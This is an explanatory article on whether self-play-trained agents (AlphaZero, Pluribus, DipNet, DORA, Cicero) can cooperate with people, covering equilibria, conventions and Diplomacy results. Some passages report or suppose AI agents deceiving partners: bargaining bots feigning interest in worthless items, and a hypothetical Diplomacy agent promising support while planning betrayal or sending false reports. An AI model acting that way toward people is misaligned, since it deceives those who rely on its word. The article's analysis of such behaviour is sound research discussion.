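# Can AI systems trained only against themselves learn trustworthy cooperation and negotiation with humans?

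## What does it mean to train only against oneself, and what makes a partner trustworthy?

Self-play trains an AI agent through games against current or past copies of itself. The idea goes back to Arthur Samuel's checkers programs of the 1950s. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists chess, Go, poker and several video games among those where self-play has since surpassed human skill. In most of these games, opponents have little to gain from helping one another. But many of the jobs people have in mind for AI agents involve trading or working with a person, where the agent has to settle on a joint plan, make offers, and then do what it offered. An agent trained only against itself may play chess well without being able to do this with people.

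### The self-play loop

The clearest case is AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of each game and no human games to study. Training ran in a cycle:

1. A neural network starts with random settings. For any position it outputs a probability $p_a$ for each move $a$, and an estimate $v$ of how the game will end.
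2. The program plays a whole game, choosing the moves for both sides. Before each move it searches ahead, using the network to pick out promising lines, and the search yields a better set of move probabilities, $q_a$.
3. The rules settle the result $z$: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the network's settings slightly to reduce $(z-v)^2 - \sum_a q_a \log p_a$, plus a small term that keeps the settings from growing too large. The squared part shrinks as the estimate approaches the real result. The rest shrinks as the network's own move probabilities approach those of the search.
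5. The updated network plays the next games, and the cycle repeats.

After four hours of training against itself, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, and the fully trained version lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish. AlphaZero also discovered the twelve openings most common among people and played them often. So in chess, an agent can learn much of how people play without seeing any human games.

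Self-play methods differ in which copy of the learner they use as the opponent. AlphaZero always used its latest network. Its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, generated games with the best version so far, and replaced it only when a newer version won more than 55% of their games. Other methods draw opponents from a population of past versions. In all of these methods, the opponents come from the same training process as the learner.

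### Policies, equilibria and talk

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions, usually by giving each possible action a probability. In rock-paper-scissors, "always play rock" is a policy, and so is "play each move with probability one third".

An equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. Formally, $u_i(\pi_i^*, \pi_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^*)$ for every player $i$ and every alternative policy $\pi_i$, where $u_i$ is player $i$'s payoff, $\pi_i^*$ is its equilibrium policy and $\pi_{-i}^*$ are the equilibrium policies of everyone else. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two suspects must each confess or lie without knowing the other's choice. Each serves seven years if both confess and two years if both lie. If only one confesses, the confessor serves one year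 and the liar eight. Confessing saves a suspect one year whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to confess, even though both would do better if both lied.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a mixed-motive game, one in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Both suspects prefer two years in prison to seven, but each would most like to be the only one who confesses. Chess is zero-sum, so whatever one side gains, the other loses.

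Some games have several equilibria that work equally well. Each is a convention, and it works only if partners share it. For example, two people who meet in a narrow corridor pass each other if both keep left or both keep right, and collide if they choose differently. Neither can tell from the shape of the corridor which convention the other uses.

Talking can help, even when it is only cheap talk, meaning messages that have no direct consequences and bind nobody. A listener can rely on "I'll keep left", because someone who has said it has no reason to do otherwise. The listener has much less reason to believe "I won't confess", because confessing would still save the speaker a year.

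### One turn of Diplomacy and one bargain

Much of the research on cooperation with people uses Diplomacy, a board game for seven players who each run a European power at the start of the twentieth century. The map has 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centres. A power can keep one army or fleet for each centre it holds, and a player who holds 18 wins outright.

Suppose it is the autumn turn of the first year and Belgium, a supply centre, is empty. France has an army in neighbouring Burgundy, Germany has one in Holland, and both want Belgium. England has a fleet in the North Sea. The players first talk privately in pairs, and England tells France that its fleet will help France take Belgium. Then all seven players write down their orders and reveal them at the same time.

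In Diplomacy, every unit has the same strength, so if France and Germany both move to Belgium without support, neither gets in. A support order adds one unit's strength to another's move. If England orders "North Sea supports Burgundy to Belgium", France enters with two against one, takes the centre, and may build another unit in the winter. The support must match the move exactly, so England's order would do nothing if France sent an army from Picardy instead. Even if England has promised this support, the rules allow it to order its fleet elsewhere or support Germany. The supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* (2022) explains that a player has to account for others being dishonest or simply changing their plans.

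This is full-press Diplomacy. In the no-press version, players can communicate only through their orders, for instance by supporting a neighbour who has not asked for it. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) measured how often one power's support for another made the difference between success and failure in human games. It did so 7.7% of the time in games without messages and 23.6% of the time in games with private messages. The share of support orders that went to other powers was about the same, at 14.7% without messages and 14.4% with them. Messages seem to have helped players support each other where it mattered, but not more often.

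Most games end without an outright winner. Researchers then usually apply sum-of-squares scoring, in which a player with $C_i$ centres receives $C_i^2 / \sum_j C_j^2$. If the seven players finish with 10, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 0 centres, the squares add up to 238. The leader gets 100/238, or 42%. The player with five centres has half as many as the leader but gets only a quarter of the leader's score, 25/238 or 10.5%. The shares add up to one, so seven equal players would average 1/7 each, or about 14.3%. This parity score is the baseline for judging an agent's results.

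Diplomacy as a whole is zero-sum because the total is fixed. Its players still have mixed motives, since any two can gain together at the expense of the other five, and a player who works with nobody rarely does well.

The bargaining game in *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) is much smaller. Two players see the same pool of five to seven books, hats and balls, and each has a private list of what the items are worth to them, adding up to 10 points. They negotiate in free text, then separately enter the division they think they agreed on. If the entries conflict, or there is no deal, both score zero.

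Ann and Ben must divide one book, two hats and three balls. For Ann the book is worth 1 point, each hat 3 and each ball 1. For Ben the book is worth 4, each ball 2 and the hats nothing. If Ann takes the hats and one ball, she scores 7 and Ben scores 8. If Ben takes the hats instead, the six points they are worth to Ann are lost. Yet Ben may gain by pretending to want the hats and later giving them up in return for a ball. In the 5,808 dialogues that Lewis and colleagues collected from people, 80.1% ended in agreement and the average score was 6.0.

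Players are tempted to be untrustworthy at different stages of a deal in the two games. In Deal or No Deal, a player who enters more than the agreed share ruins the deal for both sides, so the temptation is to misstate how much one values the items, not to break the agreement. In Diplomacy, a player can gain from breaking an agreement by taking a supply centre and keeping it.

*Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) varies how far the players' goals align in the bargaining game. A player whose own items are worth $X$, and whose partner's are worth $Y$, receives $X + \lambda Y$. With $\lambda = 0$ this is the original game, with $\lambda = 1$ the players share one goal, and with $\lambda = -1$ they are pure rivals.

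### Three starting points

Researchers use the word "self-play" for procedures that differ a good deal in what the agent has learnt from people.

An agent trained from scratch starts from random settings, with no human games or text. Examples include AlphaZero and DORA, a no-press Diplomacy agent that Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues built at Facebook AI Research and described in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021). Strictly speaking, only such agents have trained solely against themselves.

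Other agents begin with behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict what humans did in recorded games, and then switch to free self-play. Paquette and colleagues trained DipNet on more than 150,000 human games, then let it play itself for about 20,000 updates. During self-play, the reward depended only on supply centres and results. Nothing kept the agent close to the human play it had started from, and such agents can move away from it. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, found that one of them, DNVI, did so as its training went on.

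Human-anchored self-play adds a penalty for straying from a model of human play. The agent maximises

$$u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i),$$

where $\tau_i$ is the behavioural clone, which stays fixed throughout. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far two sets of probabilities differ. It is zero when they are the same, and it grows large when the agent often chooses moves that the human model thinks very unlikely. (This $\lambda$ has nothing to do with the one in the bargaining game.) A very large $\lambda$ gives an imitator of people, and $\lambda = 0$ gives free self-play. The Diplomacy agent Diplodocus, from the same 2022 work, learned in this way.

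Two agents may both have "started from human data" and end up behaving very differently, because later training kept only one of them close to that starting point.

A language model does not strictly fit any of these descriptions. Liao and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the instructions for Deal or No Deal but no example dialogues. Two copies played 500 games, and the researchers trained the model on the dialogues that scored above average. They repeated this cycle for up to ten rounds. The model had already been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so it did not learn from scratch. That writing was not a record of people playing this game, so the model was not a behavioural clone of human players. The later training also had no penalty tying it to human play. Liao and colleagues suggest that such training may work more like play within a population, because the text came from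 many people and the model can take on different personas. If they are right, two identical copies of a language model have more variety between them than two copies of AlphaZero.

Cicero, Meta's agent for full-press Diplomacy, also combined human data with self-play (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models*). Its dialogue came from a language model trained on internet text and then on messages from 40,408 human games, while its strategy came from human-anchored self-play. Copies of Cicero did not learn by talking to one another, because simulating conversations during self-play would have required an extremely large amount of computation.

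### Four properties of a trustworthy partner

"Trustworthy cooperation" covers several things that an experimenter can test separately:

- Compatibility with human conventions: the agent's actions and messages fit what people expect, so that joint plans come off. One can seat the agent among people and look at the score, or check how well its policy predicts the moves in recorded human games.
- Reliability: the agent does what it has promised or signalled. The test is to set the promise beside the later action.
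- Honesty: the agent's messages match its information and intentions at the time. Testing this takes some access to what the agent knew or planned when it sent the message. With software that is sometimes easier than with people, since Cicero, for example, computed a set of planned orders each time it sent or received a message.
- Being trusted: people believe the agent and choose to rely on it. One can ask them, or watch whom they pick as an ally.

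Basic self-play rewards an agent only for its final score, so the agent learns each of these properties only to the extent that the property raises its score in games against copies of itself.

An agent can also have one of these properties without the others. In the Belgium example, an AI agent playing England might offer France support in plain English, at the moment when a human England would, while planning to back Germany. If it does back Germany, and France never believed the offer, the agent is compatible with human convention but has none of the other properties.

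Now suppose the agent makes the offer in a private shorthand that France cannot read, adds a false report of Germany's plans, and then orders exactly the support it offered. It is reliable, but not honest, compatible or trusted. An agent that states its true plan in the same shorthand, then recalculates before the deadline and orders something else, is only honest. France might also trust England merely because England has been winning, though England doesn't deserve that trust because its messages are unreadable, its reports false and its promises empty.

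Real agents show milder versions. Lewis and colleagues found that their bargaining agents, which wrote in human language, feigned interest in a worthless item so they could concede it later, as Ben was tempted to do. Bakhtin and colleagues showed anonymised no-press games to three Diplomacy experts. One liked cooperating with a version called Diplodocus-Low best and found its efforts to support others quite human, but noticed that it seemed to reconsider its alliances every turn, which sometimes undermined its cooperation. Another expert called the same agent's cooperation poor. Three judges are a small sample, but their disagreement suggests that whether an agent seems trustworthy depends on who is judging it.

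Larger studies point the same way. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) had 241 people play Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards and give each other hints about them. Each person played four games with one bot and four with another, without knowing which bots they were, and rated statements such as "I trust the bot to do the right thing". People did not necessarily prefer the bots that scored best with other bots. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) uses data from 409 participants to develop questionnaires on how cooperative a machine partner seems. Ninety-four of them played Hanabi with a person, with a rule-based program and with a learning agent. The learning agent had practised with the rule-based program, so it was not trained by self-play alone.

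Trust can also depend on whether people think they are dealing with an AI. In an earlier no-press experiment, according to the Cicero supplement, several players said they had tried to identify the bot in order to attack it. Partly for that reason, the researchers did not tell Cicero's opponents that an AI was in the game. Cicero played 40 games with 82 people, and none of the messages during play suggested that anyone had noticed, so any trust players placed in Cicero was trust in what appeared to be another human.

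## Why does self-play work in chess and poker but carry no guarantee with human partners?

Chess and two-player poker are both zero-sum. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value, an average result that each side can secure whatever the other does. Write $u$ for the first player's average payoff, so that the second player receives $-u$. Then

$$\max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2} u(\pi_1,\pi_2) \;=\; \min_{\pi_2}\max_{\pi_1} u(\pi_1,\pi_2) \;=\; v.$$

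On the left, the first player reveals a policy and the second picks the most damaging reply. On the right, the second player goes first. By this minimax theorem, revealing one's policy is no disadvantage as long as players can randomise. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who announces "always rock" will lose to paper, but someone who announces "each with probability one third" breaks even on average against any reply, so the value $v$ is zero.

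In such a game, a player's equilibrium policies are exactly the ones that secure $v$ against any opponent, even a program built specially to beat them. If the game favours neither side, or the players take turns at each side, an equilibrium player does not lose on average. Brown and Sandholm (2019) add in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that in complicated games such a player usually wins on average, because opponents make mistakes that benefit it.

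### Why any equilibrium will do

A two-player zero-sum game can have many equilibria, but it does not matter which one a player has learned. Suppose $(A,B)$ is one equilibrium and $(A',B')$ is another. Then

$$u(A,B)\ge u(A',B)\ge u(A',B')\ge u(A,B')\ge u(A,B).$$

The first and third steps hold because the first player cannot gain by switching policy. The second and fourth hold because the second player, who wants $u$ to be low, cannot gain by switching either. The chain starts and ends with the same number, so all four payoffs equal $v$. So $A$ is as good a reply to $B'$ as $A'$ is, and $B'$ is as good a reply to $A$ as $B$ is, which makes $(A,B')$ an equilibrium too. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, called this property interchangeability.

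Self-play therefore only has to reach some equilibrium. Two laboratories could separately train chess programs to equilibrium and end up with quite different styles of play, but each program would still be safe from exploitation by the other or by people.

But self-play carries this guarantee only when it reaches an equilibrium. Programs for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2 beat top players but later lost to people who had gained experience against them. Brown and Sandholm suggest this may be because the training methods did not ensure an equilibrium. More computing power can help a good deal in such games. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent for an online strategy game that learned without human demonstrations. Given enough computation, it beat the strongest human players and held the top of the public one-against-one ladder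 for two months.

### Two allies and two conventions

Now suppose two players, North and South, want the same thing. They are allies trying to capture a province, which requires one to attack while the other supports. They choose at the same moment, without talking. Each scores 1 if one attacks and the other supports, and 0 if both choose the same role.

| | South attacks | South supports |
|---|---|---|
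| North attacks | 0 | 1 |
| North supports | 1 | 0 |

There are two perfect conventions, "North attacks" and "South attacks". Both are equilibria, but they are not interchangeable. If North follows the first and South follows the second, both attack and score 0.

Suppose an agent has learned "North attacks" by playing both seats against itself. It scores 1 in every training game. It then meets people, 90% of whom use "South attacks". Its average score is

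$$0.1\times 1+0.9\times 0=0.1.$$

An agent that happened to learn the other convention would score 0.9, slightly more than two random people would score together ($0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$). Both agents scored perfectly in training, so their training results don't distinguish them.

Two agents from separate training runs also coordinate poorly. If each run is equally likely to end in either of the two conventions, a pair scores $0.5^2+0.5^2=0.5$ on average, because half of the pairs always succeed and the rest always fail. With ten equally good and incompatible conventions, the average would fall to 0.1.

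MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, use the same kind of game to introduce a measure they call vulnerability, which is the score a policy earns with its training partners minus its worst score with new ones. An equilibrium policy in chess has a vulnerability of zero, while an agent with a fixed convention in the attack-and-support game has a vulnerability of 1, the largest possible.

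A cautious player could toss a coin and guarantee an average of 0.5 with any partner. But such a guarantee may be worth very little. In one of Nash's examples, two players each receive 1 if they match and −10 if they don't. The best average either can guarantee alone is −4.5, by tossing a coin, whereas a shared convention would give each of them 1.

### How training picks a convention

Which convention an agent learns depends largely on where its training starts. Suppose South starts out attacking 40% of the time. North succeeds 60% of the time by attacking and 40% by supporting, so it learns to attack more. Supporting then succeeds more often for South, and training ends with North attacking and South supporting. If South had started at 60%, training would have ended with South attacking and North supporting. The starting points that lead to a given equilibrium are its basin of attraction.

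In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) trained agents in a simulated traffic game. Ten agents had to cross a grid to reach their goals, and each could see only the area around it. The agents learned to keep to one side of the road in some training runs and to the other side in others. They earned high rewards with agents they had trained with and lower rewards with agents that used the other side.

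More computing power does not solve this. In the attack-and-support game, it may turn an agent that attacks 99% of the time into one that always attacks, but it gives the agent no reason to change convention. Running the training a thousand times and keeping the best agent wouldn't help either, because every run ends with a score of 1. Neither the rules nor the reward contain information about how people play. Bakhtin and colleagues, who built Diplodocus, conclude that self-play alone does not guarantee good performance with humans in cooperative games "even with *infinite* compute and memory". Their clearest example is that an agent that learned from scratch in a game with free-form messages would almost certainly not end up writing English.

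People may also use a convention that self-play seldom reaches. Lerer and Peysakhovich tested a hunting game in which players have to take a risk together to reach a joint goal, and ordinary training very rarely found the convention that the agent's future partners were using.

Self-play can still work with people. If a game has only one good way to cooperate, an agent may well find the one that people use, much as AlphaZero found the common chess openings. The risk that the agent learns a different convention from people grows with the number of workable conventions, and its training scores don't show how many there are.

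### What regret-minimising algorithms converge to

So far the example has assumed that training settles on an equilibrium. Outside two-player zero-sum games, even that is uncertain. Many self-play programs for poker and Diplomacy work by minimising regret, which is how much more a player would have scored by always choosing one particular action while everyone else did what they actually did. In a common version, regret matching, a player chooses each action with a probability proportional to its regret so far, and ignores actions whose regret is negative. An algorithm of this family ensures that average regret vanishes as the number of rounds $T$ grows:

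$$\frac{1}{T}\max_{a'}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[u_i(a',a_{-i}^t)-u_i(a_i^t,a_{-i}^t)\right]\to 0,$$

where $a_i^t$ is player $i$'s action in round $t$ and $a_{-i}^t$ are the actions of the others.

If both players in a two-player zero-sum game learn like this, their average policies approach an equilibrium. In other games, the theory promises only that the record of joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution $\mu$ over the combined actions of all players such that, for every player $i$ and every fixed action $a_i'$,

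$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}[u_i(a)]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}[u_i(a_i',a_{-i})].$$

In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no player would gain by committing in advance to a single action. The same is true of an ordinary equilibrium, where players randomise independently, but a coarse correlated equilibrium also allows their actions to depend on one another, as they do when drivers obey a traffic light.

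Suppose that during training North attacks and South supports in half of the games, and they swap roles in the other half. Both score 1 every time. Had North always attacked, it would have scored only 0.5 on average, so it has no regret. But after training, each agent keeps only its own average behavior, which is to attack half the time. If North and South now choose independently, they average only 0.5, even though they trained together. Their coordination depended on a shared history, which, as MacQueen and Wright point out, a new partner does not have.

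Self-play often works better in practice than the theory guarantees. Bakhtin and colleagues report that hedge, the regret-minimising algorithm behind Diplodocus's planning, often comes close to an ordinary equilibrium too. That would remove the problem of the missing traffic light, but the agent would still be left with an arbitrary convention. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026), which studies games used to align AI models with varied preferences, notes that there is still no general proof that regret-minimising self-play reaches an equilibrium with three or more players.

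### Mistakes and grudges

An agent could have learned the right convention and still do badly with people, because people get into situations that its copies never reach.

Suppose North and South play the attack-and-support game for ten turns, and the human partner always sticks to one convention. An agent that switches roles after a clash, and then keeps its new role, loses only the first turn with the 90% of people who use the other convention. It averages $0.1\times10+0.9\times9=9.1$ points out of 10, while an agent that never switches averages 1. But two copies of a fully trained agent never clash, so self-play never rewards switching, and what the agent does after a clash is largely accidental. No rule would work with everyone, either. If the human also switches roles after a clash, the two will clash again, so the agent would have to know how people usually react.

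Unfamiliar human behaviour does much less harm in competitive games than in cooperative ones. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with two small games in which an AI agent moves first and expects the human to reply perfectly. In the competitive game, the agent expects 3 points but gets 7 because the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it aims for an outcome worth 8 to both players, but the human makes a mistake and both get 1, the worst result available. If the agent had expected mistakes, it could have chosen a branch where they would matter less.

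Carroll and colleagues also describe a situation in their simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. A person stands near the plates and a finished soup, while the agent stands by a pot that still needs an onion. Because of the kitchen's layout, the quickest plan is for the person to fetch the onion and the agent to serve the soup. Most people would pick up a plate instead. An agent that plans for a partner who plays perfectly also heads for the plates, so nobody brings the onion.

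Self-play training usually includes some mistakes. Bakhtin and colleagues had their Diplomacy agent, DORA, occasionally choose at random from a shortlist of plausible moves, and more often in the first two turns, so it would see more varied games. This is useful practice, but random choices from a shortlist are a poor imitation of the mistakes people make when they misread the map or follow a habit.

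An agent trained only against copies of itself may not learn how people hold grudges. A person let down by an ally in the third turn of a game may refuse a deal in the eighth that would help them both, while a copy of the agent will accept if it expects to gain. An agent that has only ever betrayed copies is therefore likely to underestimate how much betraying a person will hurt its later prospects. It can also lose an ally through an honest mistake. The researchers who built Cicero warned that if an agent's messages don't fit the situation, people may choose to cooperate with others instead. Copies can learn to punish one another when they meet repeatedly and benefit from doing so, but they need not punish the same things as people, or for as long.

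### Why did self-play succeed in six-player poker?

The minimax guarantee does not hold with more than two players, even when the total payoff is fixed. *Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a game in which three players each choose 0 or 1. If all three choose the same number, no one gains or loses. Otherwise, the two in the majority gain half a point each and the third player loses a point. Everyone choosing 0 and everyone choosing 1 are both equilibria, so an agent that has learned to choose 0 by playing against copies of itself loses a point whenever it plays with two people who choose 1.

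Brown and Sandholm's program Pluribus did very well at six-player poker, though by this reasoning self-play should have been risky there too. Pluribus learned no-limit Texas hold'em from scratch in eight days on a single server. During play it refined its strategy by searching ahead, but it did not adapt to its opponents' habits. It played 10,000 hands against professionals who had each won at least a million dollars at poker, five at a time from a pool of thirteen. After a correction for luck, it won $4.80 a hand (with a standard error of $2.50) in games where the big blind, a compulsory bet, was $100. That is a very high rate at that level. In a further 10,000 hands, two professionals each played alone against five copies of Pluribus, and the copies won on average.

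Brown and Sandholm claimed no guarantee for Pluribus, their poker program. They pointed out that its algorithm might not reach an equilibrium with six players, and that an equilibrium might not be wise to play even if it did. Pluribus's success is still a counterexample to the idea that self-play works only in two-player games.

Two features of poker probably explain why self-play succeeds there. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) notes that poker strictly prohibits collusion and that players often fold early until only two remain. A player who has folded can't win or lose any more in that hand, so much of the serious betting is between two opponents with directly opposed interests. According to the supplement to Brown and Sandholm's paper, Pluribus was only minimally involved in most of the hands a human played.

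MacQueen and Wright turned this intuition into mathematics. Suppose each player's payoff were simply the sum of separate two-player contests,

$$u_i(\pi)=\sum_{j\ne i}u_{ij}(\pi_i,\pi_j),$$

with each contest having a fixed total. Real games only approximate this. Let $\delta$ be the largest error in the approximation, and let $\gamma$ be the most that a player could gain in any one contest by changing policy. In a game with $n$ players, the vulnerability of a policy learned by regret-minimising self-play is then at most $(n-1)\gamma+2\delta$.

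Both numbers have to be small, because a game can split perfectly into pairs and still be dangerous. MacQueen and Wright describe a three-player example in which players 1 and 2 attack each other while player 0 relaxes. An attacker who turns on player 0 alone gains nothing, because that attacker is left open to the other. If both turn on player 0 together, both gain and player 0 loses to each of them. Teaming up like this is a normal part of Diplomacy but is cheating in poker.

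Texas hold'em is too large for these quantities to be computed directly, so MacQueen and Wright tested three-player Leduc poker, a small game with eight cards. Among the strategies that self-play learned, $\delta$ averaged 0.009 and $\gamma$ 0.004, which gives a bound of about 0.026. On average, the bound was 2.5 times the worst loss they measured when they mixed strategies from different runs. Both $\delta$ and $\gamma$ were much higher in a toy version of Hanabi, where players depend on shared conventions. The Leduc results are good evidence about that game, but the opponents were self-taught strategies, not people, and the extension to Texas hold'em remains a conjecture.

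Self-play fails in the majority game without any collusion, so the ban on collusion cannot be the whole explanation. The majority game rewards players for making the same choice as others, and poker hardly does. A poker player can therefore ignore human conventions and lose little by it. Pluribus made far more use than professionals do of the "donk bet", which human players generally regard as a mistake. In a donk bet, a player who ended the previous betting round by matching a bet opens the next one. The bet could work without anyone else at the table understanding it, and it probably worked better if they didn't. In Diplomacy, by contrast, an unusual support order achieves nothing unless another player makes the matching move. DORA, which also learned from scratch, did well at Diplomacy among copies of itself but badly when it was the only copy among agents that had learned from human games.

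## How did agents trained from scratch fare in Diplomacy without messages?

DipNet, which learned from human games before it played against itself, provided an early warning about self-play in Diplomacy. Paquette and colleagues had copies of one agent play all seven powers and measured how often the copies' support for other powers decided the outcome. They had made the same measurement for human players.

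| | Support orders given to other powers | Of these, orders that made the difference |
|---|---|---|
| People, no-press games | 14.7% | 7.7% |
| DipNet before self-play | 7.4% | 10.2% |
| DipNet after self-play | 9.1% | 5.3% |

After self-play, DipNet supported other powers more often, but a smaller share of that support mattered. Multiplying the two columns shows that orders that both supported another power and mattered fell from about 0.75% to 0.48% of all support orders, a drop of more than a third. DipNet played these games with copies of itself, so a clash with human conventions can't explain the drop. Paquette and colleagues compare it to earlier work on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where simple learning algorithms of the same type failed to find cooperative strategies.

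DipNet gained little strength from self-play. One self-play copy playing against six copies of the earlier version won 14.0% of its games outright, while one earlier copy playing against six self-play copies won 6.2%. But the two versions earned similar ratings in games that mixed many different agents.

Anthony and colleagues also examined an agent trained with DipNet's self-play algorithm, and their results look a little different from those of Paquette and colleagues. Their agent supported other powers less often than agents that only imitated people, but when it did, the other power made the matching move more often. It also spent less time at peace with its neighbours. Both findings can be right, because Anthony and colleagues counted matching moves while Paquette and colleagues counted supports that changed the outcome.

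### Slowing the drift

Anthony and colleagues then tried a more careful form of self-play called best response policy iteration. A best response is the action that scores highest given what everyone else does. Finding the true best response in Diplomacy would take far too long, so their program approximates it. It draws a list of candidate actions for one player and a sample of what the other six might do. It tries each candidate against the same sample, estimates the value of the resulting positions with a neural network, and picks the candidate with the highest average. After many games, the networks learn to predict the chosen actions and the results, and the cycle repeats.

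The first policy in this process imitates human play, and two features slow the drift away from it. In every cycle, half of the candidate actions come from the original imitation policy, so the candidates always include human-like actions. In the strongest version, FPPI-2, the learner also responds to opponents drawn from all its past versions, which makes it less likely to adapt only to the latest one.

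The method produced stronger players. One FPPI-2 agent playing against six copies of the original, imitation-only DipNet scored 19.4%, while one DipNet against six FPPI-2 agents scored 0.8%. Here an outright win counted as 1 and survivors shared the point equally if time ran out, so parity is still 14.3%. But all the versions soon stopped improving against DipNet but kept improving against a mixture of agents trained by the same family of methods, so the later part of training seems to have taught them mostly how to beat one another.

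Compared with the imitation agents, they also helped other powers to hold a position much less often and to attack much more often, and they were in conflict with their neighbours more of the time. Anthony and colleagues did not test the agents with people, so it's hard to say whether people would have found them worse allies.

*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer et al., 2020) introduced SearchBot, an agent that used no self-play training. SearchBot learned to imitate people from 46,148 games. On each turn, it then computed an approximate equilibrium among the most likely actions, assuming that all players would return to human-like play afterwards. In 116 anonymous games on a Diplomacy website, it scored 26.6% ± 3.2% (this and later error figures are one standard error) and ranked 17th of 901 players. It became the benchmark for DORA.

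### How DORA learned

DORA, by contrast, learned from scratch. It has a value network, which estimates each player's final score from a position, and a policy network, which proposes actions. An action here means a complete set of orders for all of a player's units. On each turn of a training game, the program built by Bakhtin and colleagues goes through these steps:

1. The policy network samples 250 actions for each player, and the program keeps up to 50 of the likeliest.
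2. The program treats the turn as a small game in which each player picks one action from their list and receives the value network's estimate for the position that follows. It runs 256 rounds of regret matching to find an approximate equilibrium of this small game.
3. It looks for good actions that are missing from the lists, adds any it finds, and computes the equilibrium again.
4. Each player's orders come from the equilibrium, apart from an occasional random choice for variety.
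5. The value network moves its estimate for the current position towards the average value of the next one. The policy network learns to propose the actions that the equilibrium used.

The change to the value estimate in the last step is

$$V(s)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)V(s)+\alpha\Big(r(s)+\gamma\sum_{a}\sigma(a)\,V(f(s,a))\Big).$$

Here $s$ is the position, $a$ is one combination of all the players' actions, $\sigma(a)$ is the probability of that combination in the equilibrium, and $f(s,a)$ is the position it leads to. $r$ is the reward, $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the estimate, and $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. With seven players and 50 actions each, the sum would cover about 780 billion combinations, so the program averages over a sample of them.

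The "DO" in DORA stands for "double oracle", the search for missing actions. DORA needs this search because a player often has more than $10^{20}$ legal actions, and a network can't learn a good action that it never proposes. Bakhtin and colleagues give an example from a game in which an earlier version of the agent played France against a human Austria. France had an army in Tyrolia, next to Austria's supply centres, and the agent rated its own position highly. Only two of Austria's more than four million possible actions would have dislodged the army. People found them quickly, but neither was on the agent's list of candidate actions.

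Picking actions at random would almost never find such a move. The double oracle instead starts from actions already in the equilibrium. It chooses a place on the map and gives new orders to the player's units next to it, because nearby units usually need to work together. In training, it tries up to 1,000 of these variations for a player and adds the best one to the list if it would raise the player's expected score by enough. After training with this method, DORA's policy network could propose the Austrian move without extra search.

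Bakhtin and colleagues first tested the method on a popular two-player version of Diplomacy, in which France plays Austria on the full map. The minimax guarantee applies because this version is also zero-sum. Five top players, including the one ranked first on the website, could practise against DORA as much as they liked before 26 official games. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73% ± 12% as France, which is considered the harder side. Its overall score was 87%, or 78% after correcting for luck.

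Even so, DORA had not reached an exact equilibrium. An opponent trained to exploit it won 90.5% of the time, and 85.8% when DORA could search for new actions during play. But no human found such a strategy, and the result leaves little doubt that self-play can master the tactics of Diplomacy when there is nobody to cooperate with.

### One DORA among six others

For the full seven-player game, the researchers trained a separate DORA with smaller networks, because its games last four to five times as long and take more computation per turn. They ran games with one copy of one agent against six copies of another and scored them by sum of squares.

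| One copy of | among six copies of | Score of the single copy |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% ± 2.2% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% ± 1.5% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% ± 0.4% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% ± 1.0% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% ± 0.7% |

DORA and SearchBot each did much better when most of the players were copies of the same agent, as one would expect if the two had learned incompatible ways of working together. A single SearchBot was nearly wiped out among DORAs, though it should have done well if DORA were simply a weaker player. A single DORA scored slightly below parity among SearchBots. If DORA were simply stronger, it should have done well there, much as a single SearchBot scored 49.4% among DipNets.

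The last two rows of the table compare two agents trained by the same program with the same rules, differing only in their random starting point. Each did badly among copies of the other. If they had been equally good and compatible, both would have scored about 14.3%. These two runs show that self-play can reach more than one style of play, but not how many.

But a low score in these tests doesn't by itself show whether an agent plays badly or is just outnumbered. Being the only outsider against six identical players is hard for almost anyone. Gray and colleagues invited the first- and second-placed players of the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention to play alone against six SearchBots. Over 35 games they averaged 5.7%, worse than DORA's 11.0%. The sample is small, and no one would conclude that DORA is the better Diplomacy player.

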